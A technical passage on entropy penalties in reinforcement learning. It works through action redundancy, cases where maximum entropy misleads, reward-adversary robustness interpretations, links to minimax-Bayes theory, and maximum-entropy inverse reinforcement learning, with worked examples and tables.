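If every state has the same number of actions and the number of steps is fixed, the log n terms add up to a constant. Rewarding entropy is then the same as penalising KL divergence from the uniform policy, which is the policy the agent follows when rewards don't favour any action. If the number of actions varies, the two differ. With a KL penalty instead of an entropy bonus, the room with ten exits would be worth 0 and the agent would usually choose the corridor.

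The uniform policy depends on how someone has listed the actions. Suppose the worse of the two arms appears twice, perhaps because two buttons operate it. At a temperature of 1, the probability of the better arm falls from 0.731 to

e²/(e² + 2e) ≈ 0.576,

and expected reward falls from 1.731 to 1.576. With ten copies of the worse arm, the probability of the better one is only 0.214. Nothing about the consequences has changed.

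*Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning* (Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor, 2021) tested this in a grid of four rooms. The agent started in the bottom right corner and earned a reward only if it reached the top left within 100 steps. Its actions were up, down, left and many copies of right. With 35 copies, a uniform policy would try to move right 92 percent of the time. As the number of copies grew, SAC stopped reaching the goal.

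One way to fix this is to replace the uniform policy with another reference policy ρ, and maximise

Σ π(a) r(a) − α KL(π, ρ).

The same argument as before gives

π(a) = ρ(a) exp(r(a)/α) / Σ ρ(b) exp(r(b)/α), summed over actions b.

This has the same form as Bayes' theorem with ρ in place of the prior, though ρ describes the agent's default behavior rather than its beliefs. If ρ assigns 1/2 to the better arm and 1/4 to each copy of the worse one, the better arm's probability is 0.731 again.

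Choosing that ρ requires knowing that the two buttons do the same thing. Baram and colleagues infer this from experience by training a model to predict the agent's action from the states before and after it. If several actions could have caused the same change, they count them as one. This improved SAC considerably on simulated robot tasks with rare rewards. It made little difference when rewards were frequent, presumably because the agent needed a default less.

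The method treats two actions as equivalent if they lead to the same state, so it depends on how the states are described. If two doors lead to rooms that differ only in wallpaper colour, the doors count as different actions. Near-duplicates, such as steering by 10 or 11 degrees, raise a similar problem.

Maximum-entropy priors have the same weakness, as the cube factory showed, and the parallel is exact when actions are continuous. If a control sets a throttle x between 0 and 1, the uniform policy keeps x below 1/2 half of the time. If the control sets x² instead, the uniform policy over x² keeps x below 1/2 a quarter of the time. A reference policy removes the dependence on labels and units, as Jaynes's reference measure did for priors, but someone still has to choose it.

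### Exploration, optimisation and robustness

People give several reasons for using an entropy penalty, and each requires a different temperature at a different time. One reason is exploration. An agent that always takes the action it considers best may never discover a better one, and an entropy bonus makes it keep trying others. Eysenbach and Levine (2019) object in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* that ordinary reinforcement learning can also train stochastic policies. They add that many researchers train with entropy and then test a deterministic policy, which suggests that those researchers did not want a stochastic one.

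The entropy bonus also does not depend on what the agent has already learned. In the problem with the familiar action A and the untried action B, trying B once reveals which environment the agent is in. But at a temperature of 10, an agent that knows it is in environment 1, where B earns −9 and A earns 0, would still choose B 29 percent of the time. It would lose an average of 2.6 per step and learn nothing.

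Another reason is that entropy can make gradient-based learning easier. Suppose a softmax policy gives the better of the two arms a probability p of only 0.001. As that arm's score rises relative to the other's, expected reward increases at a rate of p(1 − p), or about 0.001, so learning is very slow. At a temperature of 1, the entropy term adds p(1 − p) log((1 − p)/p), which makes the slope about eight times as steep. Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, proves that for softmax policies with rewards between 0 and 1 at each step and no entropy bonus, the gradient's size is at most twice the policy's entropy. A nearly deterministic policy therefore almost stops learning, even if it is bad.

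The same term later keeps the policy from reaching p = 1, because the slope reaches zero at p = 0.731. Eysenbach and Levine note that a smoother problem is not obviously useful if it has the wrong solution. A natural response is to lower the temperature as training progresses.

The remaining reason is robustness to changes in the environment, which some researchers explain by interpreting the penalty as a game against an adversary. In *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, Eysenbach and Levine (2021) trained policies to push a puck to a goal and then put an obstacle in the way. The policy trained with an entropy term used many routes and often got around the obstacle, while the deterministic policy from ordinary training almost always hit it. Eysenbach and Levine also stress that only fairly high temperatures provide robustness.

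Randomness aids exploration and makes optimisation easier during training, so an agent that learns nothing more after deployment no longer needs it for these purposes. But the agent with the puck needed to act randomly when the obstacle appeared, and switching to the mean action after training would have removed that randomness.

### When the penalty misleads

Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025) argue in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* that an entropy bonus can lead to a bad policy no matter how long training lasts. This can happen in tasks that require precise actions, where a mistake leads to a state in which all actions are about equally bad. The agent can then act at random without losing anything more, and it receives the entropy bonus for doing so.

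In their simplest example, every action is a number between −1 and 1. A negative first action leads to a good state and any other leads to a bad one. In the good state, a second action between −0.1 and 0.1 earns 1 and any other loses 20. In the bad state, every action loses 1. At a temperature of 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the soft values are

good state: 0.99 × (1 + log 0.2) ≈ −0.603,

bad state: 0.99 × (−1 + log 2) ≈ −0.304.

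Here 0.2 and 2 are the lengths of the ranges of acceptable actions in each state. As with the corridor and the room, the rewards differ by 2 and the worse option has a range ten times as long, so a temperature below about 0.87 would again reverse the preference. But both states have the same range of available actions, so a KL penalty towards the uniform policy would not help.

The policy that solves the soft Bellman equations exactly goes to the bad state about 57 percent of the time. SAC went there almost every time, because its bell-shaped distribution settled in the middle of the wrong range. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Zhang and colleagues ran without an entropy bonus, learned to choose the good state.

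They also prove that a similar trap can be added to any environment with continuous actions. They insert new states between a state and its possible next states. In these new states, some actions continue as before and others lead to a dead end. By adjusting the dead ends, they can make the entropy-maximising policy choose any distribution of actions in the original state, without changing the ordinary optimal policy. If they do this at every state, the entropy-maximising policy can be as bad as the worst policy in the original environment. Since they can tailor the dead ends to any temperature, no fixed temperature above zero is safe in every environment. The theorem doesn't show how common such traps are.

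To see whether this happens in realistic tasks, Zhang and colleagues compared SAC with PPO on six simulated control problems, with five training runs each. SAC did worse at driving a vehicle along a track at high speed, flying a quadrotor by controlling its four rotors separately, and controlling a four-legged robot. It did better at balancing a two-link arm, getting around a wall, and making a one-legged robot hop.

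SAC and PPO differ in many ways besides entropy, so a comparison within SAC is more informative. Zhang and colleagues built SAC-AdaEnt, a variant that also learns a plain Q-value without the entropy terms. In states where the two estimates differ too much, the actor uses the plain one. They made the same change to soft Q-learning, an older entropy-based method. The table shows average total reward, with standard deviations.

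| Method | Vehicle | Quadrotor | Hopping robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, temperature 0.2 | −2,004 ± 868 | −475 ± 245 | 3,484 ± 324 |
| SAC, automatic temperature | −1,552 ± 637 | −667 ± 233 | 2,572 ± 901 |
| SAC-AdaEnt | −1,250 ± 725 | −248 ± 45 | 3,285 ± 958 |
| Soft Q-learning | −2,715 ± 453 | −6,083 ± 1,632 | 2,998 ± 158 |
| Soft Q-learning with AdaEnt | −2,078 ± 267 | −4,499 ± 864 | 3,116 ± 25 |

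SAC-AdaEnt almost halved the average penalty on the quadrotor task. Its gain on the vehicle task was about as large as the standard deviations, so that result is less certain. Adjusting the temperature automatically helped on the vehicle task but not on the quadrotor task, perhaps because it sets one temperature for all states, including those where precision is vital. Zhang and colleagues don't recommend SAC-AdaEnt as a practical algorithm because the two estimates are hard to compare reliably when actions have many dimensions.

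The same distortion can be useful. In the task with the wall, moving straight towards the goal brings an immediate reward but leaves the agent stuck. PPO's policy concentrated on that move, while the entropy bonus kept SAC trying more distant actions until it found a way round the wall.

The uniform default is particularly poor in reinforcement learning for language models, where each action is the next token, a word or part of a word, and there may be hundreds of thousands to choose from. During training, a model often concentrates its probability on a few tokens, which *R^3* (2026) describes as limiting exploration and causing performance to level off too early. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) also links this loss of entropy to poorly calibrated confidence. An entropy bonus is meant to counter the loss, but Shen points out that it pulls the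 model towards a uniform distribution over the whole vocabulary, in which nearly all tokens are useless at any given point. In an artificial problem with 100,000 actions, the bonus helped when 10 or 15 were optimal, but not when very few were. Shen also trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Its average score on six benchmarks was 45.0 percent without a bonus, 45.2 percent with a standard one, and 46.8 percent with one that ignores the least likely tokens and adjusts its own weight. Ignoring those tokens in effect chooses a better reference policy. A KL penalty can instead use an earlier version of the model as the reference. This makes the earlier model's mistakes part of the default, but *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) cites an argument that it also preserves entropy and reduces overfitting to misleading rewards.

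## What an entropy-penalised policy is robust against

An entropy penalty protects a policy against an adversary who sees the policy and changes the rewards, within a limit, to hurt the agent. The entropy-penalised objective exactly equals the agent's expected reward under the most harmful change the adversary can make. This adversary resembles Nature in minimax-Bayes theory but can do different things, and a policy that is safe against one can do badly against the other.

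### A bet on the agent's next action

Suppose the agent acts once, and the adversary first announces a forecast w of which action it will take. The agent then receives

r′(a) = r(a) − α log w(a),

which is its usual reward plus α times the log loss of the forecast. The adversary wants this to be small on average. Its best forecast is the policy π itself, which has an expected log loss equal to the entropy of π. So

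min over w of Σ π(a) r′(a) = Σ π(a) r(a) + α H(π),

and the right side is the entropy-penalised objective.

The forecast can also be written as a budget. Its probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so the adversary may choose any rewards r′ for which

α log Σ exp((r(a) − r′(a))/α) ≤ 0.

This is an example of convex duality, which here expresses a curved function as the minimum of a family of linear ones. For any fixed forecast, the agent's expected reward is linear in π. Taking the minimum over forecasts at each π gives the curved objective with the entropy term.

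The table uses the two arms from the previous section, with rewards of 2 and 1, and a temperature of 1.

| Policy | Expected original reward | Worst rewards (better arm, worse arm) | Expected reward after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the better arm | 2 | 2, unlimited | 2 |
| Softmax (0.731, 0.269) | 1.731 | 2.313, 2.313 | 2.313 |
| Each arm half of the time | 1.5 | 2.693, 1.693 | 2.193 |

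The softmax policy has the best worst case. The adversary's worst rewards against it are log(e² + e) ≈ 2.313 for both arms, so the agent cannot gain by switching arms. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022) call this the indifference condition in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*. The adversary's choice is the equaliser here, because it gives every policy the same expected reward. The softmax policy's expected reward depends on the adversary's choice, and would be 2.424 if the adversary forecast fifty-fifty.

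The softmax policy is therefore optimal for the worst-case rewards, but so is every other policy. As with least favourable priors, knowing the worst case does not always identify the robust policy. Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021) prove a general form of the optimality result in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*. They show that if an objective is concave in how often the agent takes each action in each state, its solution also maximises expected reward under some worst-case reward function.

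### Rewards that can fall

No forecast probability exceeds 1, so −α log w(a) is never negative. The adversary in this game therefore cannot lower any reward, and it cannot leave all the rewards unchanged either. Brekelmans and colleagues point out that most people do not want a policy that is robust only to reward increases.

They fix this by replacing the entropy term with a KL penalty towards a uniform reference policy. With n actions, the adversary's rewards become

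r′(a) = r(a) − α log(n w(a)),

and the budget requires the average of exp((r(a) − r′(a))/α) over actions to be at most 1. Every expected reward in the game falls by α log n, so the best policy is the same. For the two arms, the worst-case rewards fall by log 2 ≈ 0.693 to 1.620 each. The adversary has cut the better arm's reward by 0.380 and raised the other's by 0.620. The softmax policy is now sure to earn at least 1.620 under any rewards in the budget, including the original ones, while "always the better arm" is sure of only 1.307.

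The budget still restricts the adversary. To cut one arm's reward by 0.5, it has to raise the other's by 1.046. It can never cut a reward by more than 0.693, and it can't cut both. If the better arm is worth less than the agent thought and the other arm is worth no more, the theorem gives no guarantee.

The choice of reference policy also explains a disagreement about how temperature affects the set of allowed rewards. In an appendix to their 2021 paper, Eysenbach and Levine found that, for a given reward function, a higher temperature makes this set smaller. This is correct with plain entropy, because the adversary must raise rewards further above the originals. For example, equal increases to both arms' rewards must be at least 1.386 at a temperature of 2, compared with 0.693 at a temperature of 1. But with a uniform reference policy the set grows with the temperature, as Brekelmans and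 colleagues show. Cutting one arm's reward by 0.5 then requires an increase of only 0.668 in the other's at a temperature of 2, and is impossible at 0.5. Both versions produce the same policy and differ only in which reward changes they allow. The version with a uniform reference policy is easier to interpret because its set includes the original rewards.

### Rewards over many steps

In a longer problem, the adversary can alter the reward for each action in each state, and the same calculation applies state by state. Brekelmans and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid where the agent earns 5 for reaching a pill and loses 1 for stepping in water. When the agent is next to the pill, the adversary cuts the reward for moving towards it and raises the rewards for moving up or down towards the water. After these changes, all the moves are equally good once future rewards are included.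 At a low temperature, the adversary can do little and the agent's policy is almost deterministic.

The 2021 theorem of Eysenbach and Levine covers any policy that gives every action a positive probability. The budget is averaged over the states that the policy visits, so the adversary can use most of it in a few important states, and the set of allowed rewards depends on the policy. For rewards, this freedom does not change the worst case, because the worst rewards use up the budget exactly in every state. A fixed set with the same limit in each state would therefore give the same result.

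Eysenbach and Levine state the theorem with a positive budget ε, but the worst-case reward equals the entropy-penalised objective only if the budget is zero. Brekelmans and colleagues use a budget of zero. A positive budget lowers the worst-case reward by ε for every policy, so it does not change which policy is best. The uniform reference policy corresponds to a budget of α log n at each step.

### Changes in the dynamics

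Eysenbach and Levine's second theorem concerns changes in the dynamics, the probabilities of moving from one state to another. It applies when rewards are positive, and the agent must train on a pessimistic version of them:

r̄(s, a, s′) = (1/T) log r(s, a) + H(s′|s, a),

where T is the number of steps and H(s′|s, a) is the entropy of the next state. The logarithm makes large rewards count for less. The entropy term favours actions whose outcomes are already random, which should be harder for the adversary to exploit.

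The proof turns altered dynamics into altered rewards. The expected total reward under altered probabilities p̃ equals an average under the original probabilities p in which each path has a weight, the product of the ratios p̃/p along it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum of terms log p̃ − log p, one for each step, which act like changes in reward. The duality argument then applies to the action and the next state together. If J is the policy's entropy-penalised value under the pessimistic reward, at a temperature of 1 and with the original dynamics, the proof's steps imply

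worst-case expected reward ≥ T exp(J − ε).

The published bound omits the budget ε and fails in a simple case with one step, one possible next state and two actions that each earn 1. The agent always earns 1, but the uniform policy has J = log 2, so the published lower bound is 2. The smallest budget that allows the original dynamics here is log 2, and subtracting it from J lowers the bound to 1, which is correct. For a fixed budget, the same policy maximises the bound with or without ε.

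Training on the pessimistic reward can greatly change behaviour. Suppose two actions earn 4 and 1 at every step and do not affect what happens next. At a temperature of 1, an agent trained on the original rewards chooses the better action 95 percent of the time. An agent trained on the pessimistic reward chooses it 80 percent of the time if there is one step, but only just over 50 percent if there are 100. This happens because the factor 1/T shrinks the difference between the rewards, while the entropy bonus at each step stays the same size. The theorem's guarantee can therefore apply to a policy few people would want to use.

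Eysenbach and Levine also show that, if the actions and states are discrete, the budget is at least as large as the policy's total entropy over the T steps. They conclude that with a larger entropy coefficient, the guarantee covers more changes. Here the dependence on the policy does matter, because the guarantees for two policies can cover different sets of dynamics. A larger budget also lowers the guaranteed reward for any given J.

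### Experiments with altered environments

Eysenbach and Levine tested entropy-regularised policies in several simulated tasks besides the puck-and-obstacle task. They describe ordinary task rewards for these tests and do not mention the pessimistic version, so the results are better evidence about how such policies behave in practice than about the second theorem.

In one comparison, Eysenbach and Levine changed the masses of simulated robots after training. Policies trained with a large entropy coefficient were at least competitive with two methods designed for robustness, both of which train the agent against a second player that interferes with it. Any advantage might have come from newer learning algorithms or larger networks, so they also tried improving the other two methods. This made little difference overall, although one of those methods, with a larger network, became the best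 at controlling a one-legged robot with large masses.

In another task, the agent had to put a peg in a hole, and a search program looked for the most damaging place to move the hole. Both the entropy-regularised policy and the ordinary one succeeded almost every time when the hole moved slightly. At 1.5 or 2 centimetres, only the entropy-regularised policy succeeded, and at larger distances neither did. When the experimenters pushed a puck sideways mid-episode, only the policy trained with the largest entropy coefficient coped with large pushes.

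In a navigation task, Eysenbach and Levine found that adding random noise to an ordinary policy did not provide the same protection. The agent had to pass some penalty areas before reaching open ground. The entropy-regularised policy acted almost deterministically near the penalty areas and more randomly afterwards, and it often got around a new obstacle. The ordinary policy with added noise could also get around the obstacle, but only by straying into the penalty areas.

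They also tested adversarial rewards on four standard control tasks. Agents trained with and without entropy regularisation both earned high original rewards, but only the entropy-regularised agents earned high rewards in the worst case. This is weaker evidence of robustness than the peg task result, because the adversary's reward was r − log π. Its average is the original reward plus the policy's entropy, which is almost what the entropy-regularised agents were trained to maximise.

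The entropy coefficient also varied widely between tasks: it was 0.01 for pushing the puck and 10 for pressing a button. Eysenbach and Levine acknowledge that someone has to choose it. They add that their sets of allowed changes differ from the standard ones in robust control, so entropy-regularised policies may not be robust in the usual sense. The pessimistic reward is also hard to calculate unless the dynamics are equally random everywhere.

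### Starting from the changes that matter

A more useful approach would start with a set of possible reward functions and find the penalty that protects against it. Entropy regularisation can in principle produce any robust policy π* that gives every action a positive probability, since training on the reward log π*(a|s) at a temperature of 1 returns π*. But constructing that reward requires knowing π* in advance.

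Eysenbach and Levine tried an approximation on ten bandit problems, each with five arms and five possible reward functions. They alternated between finding a reward function whose allowed set covers all five possibilities and finding the softmax policy for that function. On a scale where the minimax policy scores 1, this method scored 0.91 on average. Choosing arms uniformly scored 0.60, and using each arm's lowest possible reward scored 0.56. The method works well here, but it depends mostly on the robust optimisation that chooses the reward function.

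*Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (Derman, Geist and Mannor, 2021) derives the penalty directly from the set of allowed changes. If only the rewards are uncertain, the penalty in each state is the largest expected loss that those changes can cause the policy. For example, if the vector of errors in the two arms' rewards can have any Euclidean length up to c, the penalty is c√(Σ π(a)²), which uses the same sum of squares as logical entropy. With rewards of 2 and 1, the agent should always choose the better arm if c is at most 1, and should choose it 69 percent of the time if c is 2. The softmax policy, by contrast, randomises at every positive temperature.

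This way of obtaining a KL penalty requires the set to depend on the policy. The adversary may cut the reward for action a by at most α log(π(a)/ρ(a)), where ρ is the reference policy, and if this bound is negative, it must raise the reward instead. Brekelmans and colleagues note that their set is larger and has a different shape, though the worst-case rewards are the same. The same penalised policy can therefore be correctly described as robust against either set.

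Derman and colleagues also show that uncertain dynamics require a further penalty, which depends on the values of the states the agent might reach. The harm from landing in the wrong state depends on how bad that state is, which the entropy of the agent's actions doesn't measure. Eysenbach and Levine's theorem avoids the extra penalty by changing the reward.

Later work uses entropy in other ways. *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards an agent for visiting a wide range of states, rather than for varying its actions. It proves stronger worst-case guarantees than action entropy provides when the changes are structured, but the method's effectiveness is sensitive to the number of trial runs used to evaluate a policy. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) combines an entropy bonus with penalties for failure. The resulting policies avoid states with few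 available actions, such as the edge of a cliff, and remain safe under stronger action noise than in training. Here, the same preference for many options that led the agent into the room with ten exits in the previous section helps keep it safe.

### The adversary who picks a prior

The reward adversary starts from one known reward function and changes it by amounts that depend on the temperature, whereas Nature picks an environment from a list. The agent can learn from experience which environment Nature picked, but not what the reward adversary changed. Their objectives also differ, as the reward adversary tries to minimise reward and Nature tries to maximise regret.

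To compare them, return to acts A and B, which have regrets of 0 and 10 and of 9 and 0 in the two environments. Under a uniform prior their expected regrets are 5 and 4.5. An agent that minimises expected regret minus α times entropy chooses A with probability

q = 1/(1 + exp(0.5/α)).

| Temperature | Probability of A | Regret in environment 1 | Regret in environment 2 | Expected regret, uniform prior |
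|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (limit) | 0 | 9 | 0 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.269 | 6.58 | 2.69 | 4.63 |
| 1 | 0.378 | 5.60 | 3.78 | 4.69 |
| 4.75 | 0.474 | 4.74 | 4.74 | 4.74 |
| 10 | 0.488 | 4.61 | 4.88 | 4.74 |
| Infinite (limit) | 0.5 | 4.5 | 5 | 4.75 |

In this game, the penalised policy is the minimax policy at a temperature of about 4.75. Even a temperature of 1 lowers the worst-case regret to 5.6, from 9 with no randomness. Temperatures above 4.75 make the policy more random than the minimax policy but raise the worst-case regret only slightly.

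The value 4.75 depends on how each adversary can change the expected regrets. When Nature shifts the prior towards environment 1, A's expected regret falls by 10 units for every 9 that B's rises. The reward adversary can also lower one act's expected regret to raise the other's, at a rate that depends on the temperature α. Both adversaries make the two acts equally bad, and at that point their rates are the same only if α is about 4.75.

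For two environments and two acts, each best in one of them, let a be the larger of the regrets from choosing the wrong act and b the smaller. The right temperature is

α = (a − b)/(2 log(a/b)).

Calculating the right temperature requires the same two numbers as calculating the minimax mixture directly, so the penalty saves no work. A temperature that suits one game also does not carry over to another. For acts C and D, with regrets of 4 and 1, the right temperature is about 1.08. At a temperature of 4.75, the agent would choose C 42 percent of the time, and its worst-case regret would be 1.69. Without a penalty, it would always choose D, and its worst-case regret would be 1.

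The reward-robustness theorem does not explain why the penalised policy can be minimax. With a uniform reference policy and a temperature of 4.75, neither environment is within the adversary's budget. Environment 1 would require raising B's loss from 4.5 to 9, but the budget allows an increase of at most 4.75 × log 2 ≈ 3.3. Raising the temperature cannot bring both environments within the budget, because they change the average losses by equal and opposite amounts and the budget condition is strictly convex. The same argument applies to any prior over environments whose regrets differ, as long as the penalty acts on the average regrets under that prior.

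### When no temperature works

In larger games, there may be no temperature that gives the minimax policy. An entropy penalty always gives the highest probability to the act with the lowest expected regret under the prior, so it can make the acts' probabilities more equal but never reverse their order. Consider the earlier problem with 100 environments, where one act has a regret of 50 in the first environment and 0 in the rest, and the other has 0 in the first and 1 in the rest. The first act has the lower expected regret under the uniform prior, so the agent chooses it at least half of the time at any temperature. The agent's regret in the first environment is then at least 25, compared with about 0.98 for the minimax policy.

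Learning creates another difficulty because the entropy penalty usually applies to each action rather than to the choice of a whole plan. In the 10-step version of A and B, the minimax policy decides once whether to try B immediately or never, and its regret is 8.26 in both environments. A Bayesian agent with a uniform prior and an entropy penalty on each action learns nothing until it tries B. Until then, B offers a higher expected reward than A as well as information, so the agent chooses A less than half of the time at each step. The chance that it never tries B in 10 steps is below 1 in 1,000, so its regret in environment 1 is at least 8.99 at any temperature, compared with 9 for an agent without the penalty. A high temperature also makes the agent keep choosing B after learning that it is bad.

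An entropy penalty on the choice between the two plans would work at a temperature of about 18.9. Multiplicative weights also applies entropy to the choice among whole policies, but it doesn't require setting the temperature to match the solution.

### A repeated search with a known prior

Eysenbach and Levine did connect entropy-regularised policies with a prior over hidden tasks in their 2019 paper. An agent repeats an episode until it happens to do what the task requires, without being told what that is. In their example, a cookie is in one of two jars, and the agent pays 1 for each attempt to find it. If the agent looks in jar i with probability π(i) every time, and the cookie is there with probability p(i), the expected number of attempts is

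Σ p(i)/π(i).

The best policy chooses each jar with a probability proportional to √p(i). This is also the entropy-regularised policy for a reward of ½ log p(i) at a temperature of 1. With prior probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the agent looks in the likelier jar two thirds of the time and needs 1.8 attempts on average. If it always looked in the likelier jar, it would never find a cookie that was in the other one.

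But the agent has to use the same policy in every episode, so it can't remember which jar it has already checked. An agent with a memory would look in the more likely jar first and then in the other, needing only 1.2 attempts on average. Randomness makes up for the missing memory. An adaptive policy in minimax-Bayes reinforcement learning has that memory.

The prior in this problem is given. If Nature could choose it, the expected number of attempts under the best policy would be (Σ √p(i))², which is largest when all the jars are equally likely. The maximum-entropy prior would then be least favourable, and the minimax policy would be uniform. This is the symmetric case, where relabelling the possibilities leaves the problem unchanged.

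### Whether anyone has connected the two games

In 2023, Kleine Buening and colleagues wrote that nobody had explicitly connected entropy penalties with minimax-Bayes theory. A limited search found no later paper that does so, though one may exist.

The closest candidates each cover either regularisation or minimax-Bayes decision making, but not both. *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2023) lists four works that relate robustness to regularisation in reinforcement learning. Three are the duality papers by Husain, Eysenbach, Brekelmans and their co-authors, in which the adversary alters rewards or dynamics, and the fourth regularises estimated values. The lecture notes *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) state a version of the minimax theorem for Bayesian regret, and Bongole and colleagues prove another, but neither version includes a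 penalty on the randomness of the agent's actions.

Goo and Hong (2026) discuss both entropy and worst-case priors, but their entropy measures the agent's uncertainty about the best actions under the prior. In one of their examples, the agent may reach any of several states and does not know the best action in each. If all the states share one best action, there is little to learn, but each failed episode rules out at most one candidate. If each state has its own independent best action, the entropy is much higher, but the agent incurs less regret for each piece of information. The prior with the most entropy is therefore not the one under which the agent incurs the most regret per piece of information.

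The two lines of work do share a source. Eysenbach and Levine describe their theorem about rewards as a simple extension of earlier results, including those of Grünwald and Dawid, whose minimax theorem also covers games in which Nature picks a prior. Both arguments start from the fact that entropy is the smallest achievable expected log loss. In Grünwald and Dawid's game, the decision maker makes the forecast and Nature chooses the distribution of outcomes. An entropy penalty reverses these roles, so the agent chooses the distribution and the adversary makes the forecast.

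## Maximum entropy in inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning uses an agent's behaviour to infer the rewards it was pursuing, whereas an entropy-penalised agent acts on rewards that somebody has specified. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed the problem in 2000. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they wanted to model how people and animals learn, and to give machines a reward function from which they could learn to behave successfully. They also thought that a reward function often describes behaviour more concisely than a policy does.

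Behaviour never fully determines the reward. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes all behaviour optimal, so it fits any record. Some ambiguities are harmless, such as whether the reward function is multiplied by ten. Gleave and Toyer (2022) point out in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that others matter, because two reward functions can match in every situation in the demonstrations but make different actions optimal elsewhere.

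### Matching features

Researchers often assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. For a driver, these might be minutes of travel, miles of motorway and left turns. If f(path) lists the total of each feature along a path and w lists the weights, the path's reward is the weighted sum w·f(path). A policy's expected reward is then w·F, where F lists the expected totals. Two policies with the same F earn the same expected reward whatever the weights are. Pieter Abbeel and Ng used this fact in 2004 to show that an imitator who matches the demonstrator's expected features does as well as the demonstrator, even without knowing the weights.

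Usually, many different patterns of behaviour have the same expected features. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the probability distribution over paths with the highest entropy, so that it expresses no preferences beyond those needed to match the features. The Lagrange calculation used for Jaynes's die gives

P(path) = exp(w·f(path)) / Z(w),

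where Z(w) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The multiplier that made the die's mean come out right has become a reward weight. Paths with equal rewards have equal probabilities, and one extra unit of reward multiplies a path's probability by e relative to the others.

The algorithm finds the weights by maximising the probability of the observed paths. The gradient for each weight is the observed average of its feature minus the average the model predicts. For example, if drivers spend less time on the road than the model predicts, the algorithm lowers the weight on minutes. It stops when the two averages agree.

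### Three routes to work

Suppose a driver can take a 10-minute, a 20-minute or a 30-minute route, and uses them for 70, 10 and 20 percent of her trips. Her average is 15 minutes. With minutes as the only feature and a weight of zero, the model makes the routes equally likely and predicts an average of 20. The observed average minus the predicted one is −5, so a step size of 0.01 moves the weight to −0.05 and the predicted average falls to 16.8. The next step moves the weight to −0.068 and the average to 15.8. The weight settles at about −0.083 per minute.

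| Route | Observed share of trips | Prediction from minutes | Prediction from minutes and bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0.70 | 0.616 | 0.70 |
| 20 minutes, over a narrow bridge | 0.10 | 0.268 | 0.10 |
| 30 minutes | 0.20 | 0.116 | 0.20 |

The second column of numbers matches her average time but not her choices. If she avoids the 20-minute route because of its narrow bridge, the bridge must be added to the model as a second feature. The weights are then −0.063 per minute and −1.32 for crossing the bridge, and the predictions match her choices exactly. Leaving out the bridge therefore overstated her dislike of each extra minute by a third.

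Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS records of more than 100,000 miles driven by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. The road network had over 300,000 segments, which they described with 22 features such as road type, speed and turns. They fitted the weights to a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from their start and end points.

| Method | Average share of distance predicted correctly | Trips at least 90 percent correct | Average log probability of actual route |
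|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% | none |
| Maximum margin | 75.3% | 46.6% | none |
| Action-based model | 77.3% | 50.4% | −7.91 |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% | −6.85 |

The maximum-margin method looks for weights that make the demonstrated routes clearly better than all others. The action-based model assumes that the probability of a driver choosing a road at a junction rises exponentially with the value of the best route from there. Maximum entropy was only slightly better at picking the single most likely route. Its advantage in log probability was larger. The difference of 1.06 means that it gave a typical actual route nearly three times the probability that the action-based model did.

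Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the difference between the last two models with three equally good routes, two of which share a first road and split later. The action-based model divides the probability evenly at the first junction, so those two routes get 25 percent each and the other gets 50. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a third, but these probabilities depend on which routes count as distinct, just as an entropy-penalised policy depends on duplicated actions.

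### Random outcomes and causal entropy

The exponential formula assumes that the agent controls which path it takes. If actions have random outcomes, the entropy of the path includes the environment's randomness as well as the agent's. Suppose one action always has the same outcome, another leads to either of two outcomes with equal probability, and all the rewards are equal. Entropy is highest when the three paths are equally likely, so to maximize it the agent would have to choose the second action two thirds of the time, although it has no reason to prefer that action.

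In 2008 Ziebart and colleagues instead multiplied each path's exponential weight by the probability of its random transitions, which they offered as an approximation for cases where randomness has little effect on behaviour. It correctly gives each action a probability of 1/2 in this example, but it can still fail badly. Gleave and Toyer describe an agent that can reach a goal worth 1 by a safe road or try a shortcut that reaches the goal half of the time and otherwise leads to a reward of −100. Without discounting, the weights are e for the safe road, e/2 for a shortcut that succeeds and almost zero for one that fails. The model therefore predicts that the agent takes the shortcut a third of the time and always reaches the goal. An agent that really took the shortcut that often would fail on a sixth of its trips, and its average reward would be about −15.8.

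The solution is to maximise causal entropy,

Σ E[−log π(aₜ|sₜ)], summed over steps t,

where π is the agent's policy. This counts only the uncertainty in each action, given what the agent has seen when it chooses. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, show that the solution follows the soft Bellman equations at a temperature of 1, with w·f as the reward. In other words, the model treats the demonstrator as an entropy-penalised agent. The shortcut now has a value of −49.5, the average of 1 and −100, and the predicted probability of taking it is about 10⁻²².

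Fitting works as before, except that each round requires solving the soft Bellman equations to predict the features. One can also replace the weighted sum with a neural network and maximise the probability of the demonstrated actions. Gleave and Toyer say this appears to work well in practice, although it loses the justification from feature matching. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) applies the principle to large populations of interacting agents.

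### Ziebart's minimax theorem

The log-loss theorem for single outcomes extends to sequences of actions. Suppose a forecaster predicts each of the demonstrator's actions from what has happened so far, and Nature may choose any behaviour with expected features F. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey proved that the maximum-causal-entropy policy, used as a forecast, minimises the worst-case total log loss.

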